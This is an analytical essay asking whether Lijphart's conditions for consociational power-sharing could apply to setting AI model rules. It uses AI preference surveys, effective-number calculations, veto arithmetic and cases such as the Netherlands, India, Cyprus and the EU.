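*Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 15,000 people directly about AI behavior, with a nationally representative sample of 3,000 from each of the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Each person saw 20 everyday requests from a pool of 60, such as a request for help talking to one's mother, and chose among four answers to each. One was a model's standard answer. The other three usually represented the two ends and the middle of a value dimension, either traditional versus secular values or security versus self-expression.

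In every country, scores had a single peak near the balanced answer, with a substantial number of people in every direction from it. If these populations were divided like the Dutch pillars, their scores should bunch around several points. The five countries also looked much alike. Zhang and colleagues suggest this is because the requests were ordinary and not political, so a survey about abortion or blasphemy might well have separated the countries more.

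The similarity between countries is more reliable than the spread within them, because each national pattern rests on thousands of people. The spread is harder to interpret. About 70 percent of the requests concerned these two dimensions, and the main analysis left out every choice of the standard answer, which Americans picked 61 percent of the time. If the requests were split about evenly between the dimensions, an average American's position on each rests on only about three choices. People who chose at random would also be scattered around the middle.

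*The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024) is older but has more detail on each person. Its 1,500 English-speaking participants, born in 75 countries and recruited in late 2023, first rated how important various qualities were in a model, then held 8,011 conversations with 21 models and scored the answers. Factual accuracy, fluency and helpfulness had average importance ratings of 86 to 89 out of 100. The average for reflecting the participant's own values was 54, with ratings spread widely on both sides in roughly a bell curve. So people disagreed even on whether a model should share their values. That makes them hard to organize around values, because many members of any religious or political group may not care whether their group has a say.

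The models in PRISM are now three years old, but researchers still build on its data, as in *PRISM-X* (2026), a series of experiments on tailoring models to individuals. *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs* (Petrova, Gordon and Blindow, 2026) has a much larger sample than PRISM, though only from the United States and Britain. Its 23,404 participants talked to two unnamed models at once and picked the better one. The study compared 28 models in all. Age divided people most. A model's rank within an age group differed from its overall rank by 2.8 places on average, compared with 1.5 for political groups and 1.3 for ethnic groups. One Mistral model came first among Americans under 35 and tenth among Britons over 54.

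Age groups make poor segments, since people move from one to the next as they age. Petrova and colleagues also found little sign that participants felt strongly about the matters closest to AI norm-setting. Participants declared a tie in 65 percent of comparisons on trust, ethics and safety, but in only 10 percent when choosing an overall winner. Perhaps a short chat on a topic the participant chose seldom reveals a difference in ethics.

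Together, these datasets suggest that AI users are not divided into the kind of groups the theory needs. Country, religion, age and education all make some difference, but none of them puts most people clearly on one side or the other.

### Sizes and organizations

A group without a clear boundary can't have a precise size. Even in the 2023 exercise, where software assigned people to groups, the published group sizes (708 and 386) add up to 92 more than the reported number of participants. Larger groups are hard to count because they are hard to define. There are rough counts of the world's Catholics, for instance, but not of the Catholics who use a given model and want it to treat moral questions in a Catholic way.

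Researchers avoid this problem by deciding for themselves how much each group should count. Zhang and colleagues took 3,000 people from each country, so Italians counted for as much as Indians, who outnumber them by more than twenty to one. Wightman and colleagues did not weight by population, so that large countries would not drive their results. Both choices are sensible in research. But if groups were to share seats or votes on a developer's rules in proportion to their size, they would fight over how much each group should count, a question the Dutch could settle by counting votes.

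Lijphart's third test is whether organizations follow the lines of division. He thinks counts of ethnic groups mislead because they omit this and the depth of the division. Such counts can make Protestants and Catholics look as divided in Germany as in Northern Ireland. AI users have plenty of organizations, but few match differences in how they use AI. Dutch Catholics and socialists had separate broadcasters, but their grandchildren can use the same chatbot and may well ask it about the same things. When Kirk and colleagues grouped the opening messages in PRISM by topic, people of different backgrounds favored somewhat different topics, but each of the 22 topics drew messages from a wide mix of people.

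There are exceptions. A religious school that adopts a model for its pupils groups users by religion. People in mainland China, where OpenAI and Anthropic do not offer their chatbots, mostly use Chinese models, so the national border also separates users of different products. But power-sharing is worth considering because groups need to decide together, and users of rival products don't need a common set of rules.

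### Would the groups stay the same?

Lijphart's fourth test is whether the groups stay about the same size, as the Dutch Catholic party did when it won between 28 and 32 percent of the vote at every national election from 1946 to 1963. Pappalardo considers this stability one of the few conditions that clearly help. In Knappskog's summary, Pappalardo sees power-sharing as a pact among minorities that are neither willing nor able to change the distribution of power. If one of them starts to shrink, its leaders may fear for their position and stop cooperating. A growing group is tempted to wait for better terms.

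Northern Ireland does not fit this argument well. The Catholic share of its population grew for decades before the 1998 agreement, yet Protestant leaders still signed it. A group that expects to shrink may prefer to settle while it is still strong. A change in group size can therefore lead to a bargain as well as break one, and it probably matters whether leaders can foresee the change.

It would be hard to predict what groups of AI users will support. No group has voted repeatedly on a developer's rules, so there is no record of support to compare with the Dutch elections. The indirect evidence suggests that support would be unstable. In PRISM, the qualities that people called important beforehand were only weakly related to the reasons they later gave for preferring a model, though the task's design may partly explain this. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated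 Human Preferences* (2026) argues that the same person may want one kind of answer when idly exploring a topic and another when making a critical decision. Users can also change products in a minute, much more easily than people can leave a church. And because new models keep raising new questions, people who agreed about last year's rules may disagree about this year's.

The Dutch pillars were not permanent either. The Catholic party's vote fell to 26.5 percent in 1967 and to less than 18 percent in 1972, as people left the churches and voted more freely. If cooperation among leaders depended on stable segments, it should have declined along with them. Ruud Koole and Hans Daalder, in the same 2002 journal issue as Lijphart's essay, find that it declined only for a time. Dutch politics became more adversarial after the 1960s, but leaders went back to seeking consensus in the 1980s, although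 the pillars had virtually disappeared by then and did not return. Lijphart agrees that consensus partly returned. On his broad index of consensus in government, the Dutch score fell only from 1.34 for 1945 to 1970 to 1.16 for 1971 to 1996. Austria and Germany both scored below 0.3 in the later period.

So leaders can keep sharing power after the segments dissolve, which weakens the case for stable segments as a requirement. But this gives little reason to expect power-sharing to work for AI. Dutch leaders in the 1980s had inherited parties, advisory councils and habits of negotiation from the pillarized decades. The case shows that such habits can outlive the groups that formed them, but it is no evidence that people could create them without first having the groups.

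### Separation without territory

Geographical concentration is the condition scholars most often link to successful power-sharing, and AI users don't meet it. A model's Muslim users, its socialist users and its elderly users live all over the world. How much this matters depends on how geographical separation is supposed to help.

Knappskog describes two ways that living apart can help groups share power. First, their members meet less often, so they have fewer occasions for confrontation and violence. Second, if each region governs itself, the groups have fewer disputes to settle together. For example, if each region runs its own schools, the national parliament no longer has to choose a single curriculum. Because each region's population is more uniform than the whole country's, fewer people live under rules they reject.

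The first has little relevance to AI, because people who use the same chatbot don't meet through it, and any quarrel between them is over the rule they share. The second could matter a great deal, and it doesn't require groups to have separate territories, since the Dutch pillars ran separate schools in the same towns. Belgium does something similar in Brussels, where Dutch and French speakers live side by side and separate language communities provide for their schools and cultural life.

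The equivalent for AI would be different default behavior for different communities. In an example from Zhang and colleagues, someone tells a chatbot that they are struggling with a loss. One group of users would like it to talk about the support their faith can bring, while another would prefer secular advice about allowing time to heal. If each group gets its own default, neither has to outvote the other.

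Researchers can already build such defaults, at least for countries. *PALMs* (2026) trains a separate model for each of five national populations, using comparisons Zhang and colleagues collected from 3,603 paid annotators in a companion to their survey. *Steerable Cultural Preference Optimization of Reward Models* (2026) uses PRISM to build reward models, which score answers during training, for seven countries, including Chile, Israel and South Africa. *PLURAL* (Agarwal, Shukla and colleagues, 2026) turns a values survey covering 92 countries into about 500,000 artificial training examples for 20 of them. In blind comparisons, 176 evaluators in India, Brazil and Japan judged the adapted answers more representative of their national values.

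An answer can represent a nation's values well and still not be the one a particular citizen wants. If opinion within countries is even roughly as varied as it appears, a default for all of India would suit some Indians and irritate many others. Agarwal and colleagues recognize this and tried to preserve the diversity within each country in their data. Jiang, Sorensen and colleagues (2024) object to sorting people into fixed demographic categories at all, because it hides individual differences and can become stereotyping. They would adapt models to individuals instead.

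Individual settings would probably satisfy more people than national defaults, but they are not segmental autonomy. Dutch Catholics ran their own schools and could change them without asking anyone else's permission. If a developer designs a "Catholic" default from survey data, Catholics get a product that the developer can alter or withdraw. For the default to be self-rule, some Catholic body would have to write it, and other Catholics would have to accept that body's right to do so. Someone would also need a way to tell who the default applied to. Users could choose it themselves, much as parents enroll a child in a school, or the developer could guess their religion from their messages, which many would find offensive.

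Separate defaults can't settle everything. Some rules, such as the refusal to help with biological weapons, have to apply to everyone. Others cover conduct that affects people in other communities. A Muslim who objects to mocking pictures of the Prophet is unlikely to accept a model that refuses to draw them for Muslims but draws them for everyone else. Separate defaults work best for matters like the advice on grief, where the answer one user gets doesn't affect anyone else.

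Pappalardo objects more generally that separation preserves a conflict without solving it. People who never deal with the other side know it only through stereotypes, and a group that has won some autonomy tends to ask for more, as he thinks happened in Belgium after 1970. Lebanon's strict division by religious community did not prevent the civil war that began in 1975 and may have helped to cause it. It is too early to know whether separate AI defaults would have similar effects. But people increasingly ask chatbots to explain what their opponents believe, and a model trained to please one community could easily give them a caricature of those beliefs.

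### Do cross-cutting divisions help?

The data suggest that divisions among AI users cut across one another. When Wightman and colleagues reweighted their respondents so that every country had about the same mix of education, income, religion and other characteristics, the gaps between countries hardly shrank. Country and social background therefore have separate effects, so a Bulgarian professor may side with Swedish professors on one question and with Bulgarian farmers on another.

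In 1977, Lijphart thought cross-cutting divisions favored power-sharing, though he later dropped them from his list of favorable conditions. People who are opponents on one question and allies on the next have a reason to stay on good terms, and no single line splits the population in two. His example was Belgium, where he thought the language division cut across both religion and class, so Catholics or workers could act together across the language border.

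Knappskog reports two objections from Pappalardo. The first is that some divisions always matter more to people than others, and that the most important one will keep causing conflict whatever else cuts across it. The second is that cross-cutting divisions can do harm, because they leave segments barely united or organized, under leaders who don't represent them well. For example, a leader whose followers disagree about class can't promise much on their behalf in a negotiation about religion.

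Scholars disagree about whether Belgium's divisions cut across one another, so the Belgian case does not settle the dispute. The political sociologist Stein Rokkan pointed out that historically the divisions largely coincided. French was the language of the elite throughout the country, but the north was rural, Catholic, and Dutch-speaking, while the south was industrial, secular, and French-speaking.

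Lijphart and Pappalardo may both be right, because their claims apply to different stages. Cross-cutting divisions make a population less likely to split into hostile camps and so less likely to need power-sharing. If it does need power-sharing, the same divisions make it harder to find negotiating partners who can carry out what they agree to. If both are right, AI users would have less reason than the Dutch of 1917 to fear permanent defeat by a hostile majority, but they would also be less able to bargain if such a majority formed.

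Some people do seem to be repeatedly on the losing side. In Wightman and colleagues' data, agreement with AI models was lower among people who were poorer, less educated or more religious, and lower in some Balkan and Baltic countries than in Scandinavia. Muslims had the lowest agreement of any social group. These disadvantages largely add up, so a poor and devout person in Bulgaria is likely to be further from the models than someone with only one of these traits. The people furthest from the models have a common complaint, but they might not want the same remedy. A Bulgarian Orthodox pensioner and a young Muslim in Sweden could both find a model too secular and still disagree about what it should say instead.

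## Are there few groups, of similar size and means, with none in the majority?

Whether AI users meet Lijphart's conditions on the number and size of groups depends on how one sorts them. If they resemble the world's population, sorting them by religion comes close to his ideal of three or four groups with no majority. Sorting them by country gives far too many groups, and in the 2023 American exercise one of the two opinion groups was a clear majority. AI users more clearly fail his conditions on population size and equality, since they number more than a billion and people in rich countries use AI much more than people in poor ones. The groups counted here are also mostly categories of people rather than organized segments.

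### Why the numbers should matter

A solid majority has little reason to share power, because it can win every vote alone. In *The Puzzle of Indian Democracy*, Lijphart (1996) calls a solid majority the most serious obstacle to power-sharing and the main reason it failed in Cyprus. Greek Cypriots made up almost 80 percent of the population and Turkish Cypriots 18 percent, but the 1960 constitution gave the Turkish side three of the ten ministers, 30 percent of public posts and 40 percent of the army. According to Schneckener, the Greek side complained of Turkish privileges, while the Turkish side saw most of these rules as necessary protection. In 1963 the Greek president, Makarios, proposed thirteen changes that would have led to Greek majority rule, and the Turkish side left the government.

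Majority rule can keep a divided country calm for a time. Ian Lustick calls it "control" when one group keeps a country stable by dominating the others instead of governing with them. Lijphart accepts that control explains four decades of civil peace in Northern Ireland, but points out that the peace broke down in the late 1960s.

Carciumaru (2012), in *Managing Diversity*, compares India with Sri Lanka, which he thinks had much more favorable conditions at independence. Sri Lanka's governments built a centralized state that served the Sinhalese majority, and a fairly mild conflict with the Tamil minority grew into a long civil war. India's leaders met many of their minorities' demands. Carciumaru blames the choices of Sri Lanka's leaders. But those leaders could win elections on Sinhalese votes alone, and no language group in India was large enough to do the same. So the comparison also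 supports Lijphart's view that a majority group is the most unfavorable condition.

Similar size matters even when no group has a majority. Suppose one group has 45 percent of the votes and four others have 15, 15, 15 and 10 percent. The large group can govern with any one of the others, so it can choose the partner that asks for the least. The small groups can keep it out only if all four combine. If there are instead four groups with 25 percent each, every group needs two partners, and each is as useful a partner as any other.

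Bargaining gets harder as the number of groups grows. Three groups form three pairs that have to get along, while twenty groups form 190. According to Knappskog, though, Lijphart preferred a balance among several groups to a balance between two, because with several it is almost impossible for one to dominate.

These conditions can conflict. Lijphart counts India's large number of groups, including speakers of fourteen major languages, as unfavorable to power-sharing. But he counts the balance of power among them as favorable, and that balance exists largely because there are so many groups.

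### Counting groups by weight

A simple count treats a group of a thousand people like a group of a billion. Political scientists therefore often use the effective number of groups, which gives large groups more weight. If *p* is each group's share of the population, the formula is

*N* = 1 / Σ*p*²

The measure is one divided by the sum of the squared shares. Two equal groups give 1 / (0.25 + 0.25) = 2.0, and three equal groups give 3.0. A group of 80 percent and another of 20 percent give 1 / (0.64 + 0.04), or about 1.5. Lijphart uses these cases to explain the measure, and adds that two large groups and a smaller one give about 2.5.

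We can sometimes tell from the effective number whether any group has a majority. If *N* is below 2, some group does, because without a majority the squared shares add up to at most one half, which makes *N* at least 2. If *N* is 4 or more, no group does, because the square of a majority share is more than one quarter, which alone would put *N* below 4. Between 2 and 4, the answer depends on the shares themselves. For example, groups of 55, 33 and 12 percent give 2.35. One study gives the same figure for Belgium, where Dutch-speakers are the majority.

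Lijphart calls the precision of such counts deceptive because they leave out how deep and how organized a division is. The same study gives the Netherlands, his original example of a divided society, an effective number of 1.08, which would make it almost completely uniform. The study counted ethnic groups, but the Dutch pillars were divided by religion and ideology. Even a count of religions would have missed the split between supporters and opponents of the church in Catholic Belgium and Austria. The study also gives Luxembourg 1.63 and India 1.72, and Lijphart questions whether Luxembourg is really almost as divided as India.

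### The same users, sorted three ways

Religion gives the most favorable result for AI. The Pew Research Center estimated in 2025 that 28.8 percent of the world's people in 2020 were Christian, 25.6 percent Muslim, 24.2 percent religiously unaffiliated, 14.9 percent Hindu and 4.1 percent Buddhist. Another 2.2 percent belonged to other religions and 0.2 percent were Jewish. The squares of these shares add up to 0.231, so the effective number of groups is 4.3. No group has a majority, and the three largest are close in size.

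This figure depends on treating the unaffiliated as one group, although they include both convinced atheists and people with no particular religion. Counting each unaffiliated person as a separate group raises the effective number to 5.8. The figure also describes the world's population, not the users of any model. A large share of the unaffiliated live in China, where people mostly use Chinese models, so they probably make up a smaller share of an American chatbot's users than of the world's population.

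The effective number is much higher if the groups are countries. Anthropic's Economic Index of September 2025 attributed 21.6 percent of conversations with Claude to the United States, 7.2 percent to India and 3.7 percent to Brazil, which ranked third. The squares of these shares add up to 0.053. If all the other conversations came from very small countries, they would add almost nothing to that sum, and the effective number would be about 19. If they came from countries with shares as large as Brazil's, they would add about 0.025, and the number would be about 13. The true figure is between these two. The data cover only one company's product and count conversations instead of people, but the figure is so far above four that better data would hardly change the conclusion.

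These data aren't enough to calculate an effective number of language groups. Grouping by language would merge many Spanish-speaking countries into one group, which always lowers that number, but it would also split India into many groups.

The opinion groups of 2023 fail this condition for the opposite reason. Their published sizes were 65 and 35 percent, which gives an effective number of 1.8 groups. The larger group could have won any vote on which it was united.

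| How people are sorted | Largest group | Effective number | Is there a majority? |
|---|---|---|---|
| World population by religion, 2020 | 29% | 4.3 | No |
| Conversations with Claude by country, 2025 | 22% | 13 to 19 | No |
| Opinion groups in the American exercise, 2023 | 65% | 1.8 | Yes |
| *For comparison:* | | | |
| Cyprus by community, 1960 | 80% | 1.5 | Yes |
| India by religion, 2011 | 80% | 1.5 | Yes |
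| India by mother tongue, 2011 | 44% | 4.6 | No |
| European Union by member state | 19% | 10 | No |

### Who chooses the division?

Whether India has a majority group depends on how its groups are defined. By religion, its effective number of groups is the same as that of Cyprus, where power-sharing lasted three years. By mother tongue it is 4.6, with Hindi the largest language. Lijphart put the Hindu share at about 83 percent, but argued that language, caste and sect divide Hindus so thoroughly that India has only minorities, so he counted the most important condition as met.

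That judgment was sound only as long as Hindus did not vote on the basis of their shared religion. A University of Texas account of Indian politics observes that appeals to a shared Hindu identity, spread by mass media, had begun to form a religious community that could overcome its internal divisions. The Bharatiya Janata Party (BJP), the main Hindu nationalist party, won a majority of seats in the lower house of parliament in 2014 and 2019, then lost its majority in 2024 and continued in coalition. Adeney and Swenden (2019), in *Power Sharing in the World's Largest Democracy*, report that more than half of Indians, including some who did not vote for the BJP, had come to agree that democracy means following the will of the majority community. The relative sizes of India's religious groups had changed only slightly, but politicians had made the religious division matter more in politics.

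People in power can also refuse to count how large each group is. Lebanon's power-sharing system gave Christians the larger share of seats, based on a 1932 census. According to Butenschøn (1985), in *Conflict Management in Plural Societies*, the country held no official census after that because Christians knew it would reveal a Muslim majority and undermine their privileges. He thinks the outdated shares help explain the civil war that began in 1975.

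For AI, the developer or the researchers it works with would usually choose how to divide people into groups, and that choice could decide the outcome. Suppose that devout people make up 30 percent of every country, and that 30 percent of the devout and 80 percent of everyone else support a proposed rule. Support is 65 percent in every country, so the rule passes if the groups are countries but fails if the devout are a group, because 70 percent of them reject it. A developer that wanted the rule could get it passed, without misreporting any votes, by organizing its consultation by country.

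This can happen even when the developer acts in good faith. Samples by country are easy to buy from survey companies, and people in many places may not want to tell an American company their religion. A developer could reduce the problem by fixing the groups before anyone drafts a rule, or by letting people state which group they belong to. It could also require consent under several divisions at once, such as country and religion, though each added division would create more groups that could block a rule.

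### What happens to vetoes as groups multiply

Suppose each group blocks one proposal in ten, independently of the others. With three groups, about 73 percent of proposals get past all of them (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9), but with twenty groups, only about 12 percent do.

The effective number is a poor guide here because a small group's veto blocks a proposal just as a large group's does. If each of Pew's seven religious categories had a veto, only 48 percent of proposals would pass, compared with an estimate of about 64 percent based on their effective number of 4.3. Giving vetoes only to the large groups would block fewer proposals, but it would leave out the small minorities that need a veto most.

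Real objections are rarely independent. If all the groups object to the same tenth of proposals, 90 percent pass no matter how many groups there are. Christians, Muslims and Hindus, for example, might all reject a rule that let a model mock religion. But if no two groups object to the same proposal, each additional group blocks another tenth, and with ten groups nothing passes.

| Groups with a veto | Objections always coincide | Objections are independent | Objections overlap as little as possible |
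|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 90% pass | 73% pass | 70% pass |
| 7 | 90% pass | 48% pass | 30% pass |
| 20 | 90% pass | 12% pass | None pass |

How much the groups' objections overlap therefore matters little with three groups, but with twenty it could determine whether the system works. Nobody has measured this overlap for religious or national groups' objections to AI rules, so the 12 percent figure is only an illustration.

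The calculation also treats the proposals as fixed and the vetoes as independent. In practice, drafters learn what each group will refuse and change the text before a vote. Groups can also trade, as the Dutch parties did in 1917. But a group that can block everything may threaten to block rules it doesn't mind to win concessions on others.

How often each group objects matters at least as much as the number of groups. If twenty groups each blocked one proposal in a hundred, 82 percent would pass, more than if three groups each blocked one in ten. This is why Lijphart's veto covers only vital interests and he thinks it works best when groups rarely have to use it.

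Lijphart found one clear use of the minority veto in India, in a dispute over separate family laws for religious communities. In 1985 the Supreme Court ruled that Shah Bano, a divorced Muslim woman, was entitled to financial support from her former husband. Muslim leaders saw the ruling as an attack on Muslim family law and persuaded the government to reverse it with a new act in 1986. Critics called the act hostile to women. So even a veto that a group seldom uses can harm some of its own members. A religious group with a veto over AI rules might likewise use it against the wishes of its women or young people.

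### Is a large population an obstacle?

One of Lijphart's favorable conditions is a small population. Small countries also get involved in fewer foreign disputes. India, with 900 million people when he wrote in 1996, was the obvious problem for this condition. It had been democratic almost continuously since 1947, and most scholars, including Lijphart, had thought its government was mainly majoritarian. If so, a deeply divided democracy had survived without power-sharing, which was highly unlikely under his theory.

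In 1996 Lijphart concluded that India had been consociational all along. The Congress party governed alone for most of the period, but it drew its ministers from all the main religious, linguistic and regional groups. Muslims held close to a proportional share of about twenty cabinet posts, and so did Sikhs, who made up only about 2 percent of the population. From the 1950s the government redrew state boundaries along language lines, so that most large language groups had a state of their own. Religious and linguistic minorities could run their own schools with public money. Non-Hindi regions had an informal veto over making Hindi the only official language.

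By Lijphart's count, India met seven of the nine conditions and failed only on the number of groups and the size of the population. But the political scientist Myron Weiner had suggested that India's size helped it, because conflicts stayed local and did not directly endanger the central government. Lijphart found this plausible. He proposed that growing size makes power-sharing harder up to a point and easier beyond it, though India was his only evidence that it becomes easier.

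Critics, whose objections Adeney and Swenden summarize, deny that India shared power in the way Lijphart describes. The minority ministers belonged to the Congress party and did not lead their communities, and prime ministers kept them out of the most powerful posts. The lowest castes and tribal peoples held about a tenth of the senior government positions reserved for them under official quotas. Jawaharlal Nehru, the first prime minister, resisted the language-based states and gave way only when the demand for them threatened his party's unity. Adeney and Swenden themselves start from the hypothesis that India was not a power-sharing democracy between 1952 and 1989, although it had elements of one, and that it came closer to being one in matters of caste and territory as coalition governments replaced one-party rule.

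If the critics are right, India is weaker evidence that power-sharing can work on a very large scale. It would still be evidence that some power-sharing devices can, since even the critics agree that the language-based states gave groups a good deal of self-rule. The evidence on religion is less encouraging. Adeney and Swenden find that Hindus, about 80 percent of the population, held more than 90 percent of the posts in recent cabinets, and that Muslims were the most under-represented group in cabinets since the 1990s.

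#### The European Union

Scholars have applied the consociational model to the European Union since the 1970s. The segments are its member states, of which there are now 27, with about 450 million people in total. They differ so much in size that their effective number is only about ten. Unlike AI users, each state has an elected government that can negotiate for its people and carry out what it agrees to.

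Even with these advantages, the EU gives each member a veto only in some areas, such as taxation and most foreign policy. Most other laws need the support of 55 percent of the member states, representing at least 65 percent of the population. Wider vetoes could block most laws, which may be why the EU limits them. If each of 27 members independently blocked one proposal in ten, only 6 percent would pass. The EU also leaves most decisions on schools, pensions and policing to its members, which keeps some of the most divisive questions off the common agenda.

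#### More than a billion users

There are more AI users than people in the EU, or in India when Lijphart reclassified it. The total may not matter much if a few dozen people negotiate for everyone, but it affects which groups seem too small to include. One percent of a billion users is ten million people, more than the population of Switzerland, yet a group of that size adds only 0.0001 to the sum of squared shares and hardly changes the effective number of groups.

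The number and difficulty of the decisions are a bigger obstacle. A small country can stay out of most foreign quarrels, but users will ask a popular chatbot about Kashmir, Taiwan and Jerusalem, and it has to respond in some way. Its rules cover disputes that the Dutch party leaders never had to settle. India and the EU make fewer decisions centrally by leaving many to their states. A developer could similarly set separate defaults for each group, but only where one group's answers don't affect another.

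Weiner's argument that size can help does not easily apply to AI. Conflicts in India stay local because different states have different governments and laws. When a developer changes a model's default behavior, the change can reach users in every country on the same day, and a dispute that begins in one country can quickly become a dispute about the rule for every country. So AI users have the disadvantages of a large population without the local boundaries that may have made those disadvantages manageable in India.

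### Unequal means

Socioeconomic equality, the other condition Lijphart ranks highest, affects both sides of a bargain. A poorer group is likely to see each decision as part of a wider injustice, and a richer group has more to lose from sharing. In Cyprus, the Turkish minority was worse off at independence, and Schneckener reports that the gap then grew. In Belgium and South Tyrol, the disadvantaged group was catching up around the time the two sides agreed to share power. These cases suggest that whether the gap is growing or shrinking may matter as well as its size.

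AI use follows income closely. Microsoft estimated that in the second half of 2025, 24.7 percent of working-age people in the richer countries of the "Global North" used AI, compared with 14.1 percent in the "Global South". The gap grew from 9.8 to 10.6 percentage points in half a year. The gap is much wider for Claude. By the shares in Anthropic's index, the average American used Claude about thirteen times as much as the average Indian. Claude is popular for programming and other professional work, so its users are probably richer than AI users in general.

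AI also works less well in some languages than in others. In the tests cited in *Epistemic Subordination*, the best models gave about twice as many wrong answers in languages such as Swahili as in English. Developers could narrow that gap without any change in people's incomes. Until they do, speakers of those languages have less reason to use AI, and so appear less often in the conversations and ratings that developers learn from.

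These are differences between countries and languages, but Lijphart's condition concerns differences between segments, which may not follow the same lines. In India he found that rural Hindus and Muslims had very similar literacy rates, while in the cities about two thirds of Hindus could read, compared with half of Muslims. He still rated India favorably, because differences within each religious and language group were much larger than those between groups. The same may be true of the world's Christians, who include both rich Americans and poor Congolese. If so, sorting AI users by religion would give fewer and more equal groups than sorting them by country.

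Lijphart also accepts that political power can make up for poverty. India's Hindi-speaking areas were poorer than the rest of the country but had more influence on the central government. Malaysia had a similar balance between economically strong Chinese and politically strong Malays. AI shows little sign of such a balance. The United States has the most conversations with Claude, far more money than most countries, and the headquarters of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. The countries that use AI least have little influence over the companies that build it.

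#### Users and people affected

All the usage figures leave out people who never open a chatbot but are affected by AI. An employer may use a model to sort their job applications, or a bank to assess their loans. A model can also spread a false account of their religion to millions of people. Lijphart did not face this problem, because a country's laws apply mostly to its own residents, and most adult residents can vote.

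Including these people would change the relative sizes of the groups as well as the total. If a 100-seat council on AI rules gave countries seats in proportion to their use of Claude, the United States would have about 22 and India 7. If seats were in proportion to population, the United States would have 4 and India 18. Americans would therefore have good reason to prefer allocation by use, and Indians allocation by population. Allocation by use gives most weight to people who know the product well and can afford it. Allocation by population gives many seats to people who have never used Claude and may care little about its rules, though some of them will be harmed by its mistakes.

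## Are there leaders who could strike bargains and keep their followers?

AI users have no leaders who could bargain for them as the heads of the Dutch pillars did in 1917. Religious bodies come closest, because some have leaders whom millions of members recognize, but so far they have only advised developers. The heads of AI companies could more easily strike a deal among themselves, but they don't represent groups of users, and American competition law makes some deals risky.

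### What leaders and followers have to do

*On the Development of the Concept of Consociational Democracy* (Bishara, 2018) lists four requirements for leaders that Lijphart set out in *Consociational Democracy* (1969). Leaders must be able to accommodate the rival demands of the groups they lead. To do that, they must join forces with the leaders of opposing groups, which takes a commitment to keeping the system together. They must also understand the danger of a country splitting into hostile camps.

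Bishara objects that these are really a single requirement, that leaders be realistic and open to compromise. But leaders can meet one and fail another. Schneckener recounts that in the 1950s Greek Cypriots demanded union with Greece, Turkish Cypriots demanded partition, and the conflict turned violent. When their leaders took office together in 1960, they must have known the danger of fragmentation, but they were not committed to the state they were supposed to run.

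The theory also requires followers to accept what their leaders agree to. In 1972 the political scientist Eric Nordlinger called this relationship a "structured predominance" of elites over everyone else. Schneckener describes two forms it can take. In one, leaders negotiate behind closed doors and can count on their followers to go along. In the other, leaders depend so heavily on their followers that the followers in effect have a veto, so the leaders have to persuade them to accept the agreement. These leaders need to appear to have won the negotiation, and they will struggle to get support for the agreement if they voice doubts about it.

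Lijphart thought leaders of tightly knit groups could more easily strike bargains and keep their followers, because a united group supports its leaders. Bishara disagrees, arguing that the sectarian feeling that unites a religious community also threatens any coalition with other communities. If he is right, the leaders with the most loyal followers may have the least room to compromise.

### Three bargains

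Belgian leaders had the most freedom to bargain. In 1918 they agreed at Loppem to introduce universal male suffrage, and party leaders later settled several of the country's worst disputes in private pacts. In the School Pact of 1958, for example, Catholics, socialists and liberals ended a long fight over money for state and Catholic schools. But the Egmont Pact of 1977, which would have given the regions more power, collapsed the following year, and Flemish nationalists who rejected it formed a more hardline party, the Vlaams Blok.

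In South Tyrol, the leaders of the German-speakers' main party needed their members' approval for a package they had secured in 1969 after years of talks. It gave the province much wider self-government and promised German-speakers a proportional share of public jobs, but many members thought it offered too little. The party's leader, Silvius Magnago, put it to an assembly of delegates, and about 53 percent voted for it. Because the party represented most German-speakers, the vote largely settled the matter for the whole community.

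Brian Faulkner, the leader of Northern Ireland's largest Protestant party, lost a similar vote. In late 1973 he agreed to govern with the main Catholic party and to set up a Council of Ireland, which would link the province with the Irish Republic. Many Protestants saw the council as a step toward a united Ireland. In January 1974 his party's governing body rejected the Council of Ireland by 427 votes to 374. Faulkner resigned as party leader but stayed on as head of the joint government. The next month, Protestant opponents of the agreement won 11 of Northern Ireland's 12 seats in the British parliament. In May a Protestant general strike brought down the joint government.

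Faulkner and Magnago both faced almost evenly split parties, and a shift of a few percentage points would have reversed either vote. Nobody could have predicted results that close from a list of background conditions. But Faulkner also had determined opponents outside his party. Schneckener points out that the talks had excluded the political wings of the armed groups on both sides, and that many Protestants regarded the agreement as a British and Irish "dictate".

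Most of these groups took part in the 1998 negotiations. The main Protestant and Catholic parties then campaigned together for the agreement in a referendum, and 71 percent of voters approved it. A leader could now point out that both the voters and a party council had consented.

### Why would leaders give up power?

Lijphart expects leaders to compromise because they fear what will happen otherwise. Donald Horowitz thinks this fear gives them too little reason to compromise. In *Conciliatory Institutions and Constitutional Processes in Post-Conflict States* (2008), he points out that the leaders of a majority group would have to trade power they could win at the polls for a system in which a minority can block them.

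Leaders might strike bargains out of statesmanship if they were more tolerant than their followers. Horowitz finds the evidence for this mixed at best, since leaders in some countries are no more tolerant than their followers, and in others they are less tolerant. If willing leaders do join a coalition with the other side, rivals can accuse them of selling out and form more hardline parties that take their voters. Horowitz therefore favors voting rules that reward moderation by making candidates seek support from other groups before they take office.

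Horowitz (2014), in *Ethnic Power Sharing*, found that 78 countries in the most conflict-prone regions had at least one serious incident of ethnic conflict between 1980 and 2010. Only about 20 of them adopted rules or practices for sharing power in central government, even counting those with a single power-sharing device and excluding only deals meant to be temporary. Many of these arrangements never took effect or ended within three years. Nine proved durable, and four to six, at most 8 percent of the 78, achieved what he considers a reasonable degree of sustained power-sharing.

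Unlike Lijphart's list of eleven agreements, this count includes countries whose leaders never agreed. It doesn't give a failure rate for power-sharing, because many of the 78 may never have tried it and some may not have been divided deeply enough to need it. Horowitz also counted countries that used his own preferred methods, so the low total is evidence against his remedy as well as Lijphart's.

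Supporters of Lijphart's theory can reply that fear is also a motive for sharing power. Horowitz accepts that majorities sometimes agree to share power when they are weak or expect to become weak, as in Northern Ireland in 1998. Leaders can also protect a bargain from their rivals. In the Dutch election of 1917, the parties agreed not to contest some seats held by sitting members so that the constitutional changes would pass, and this gave voters less choice.

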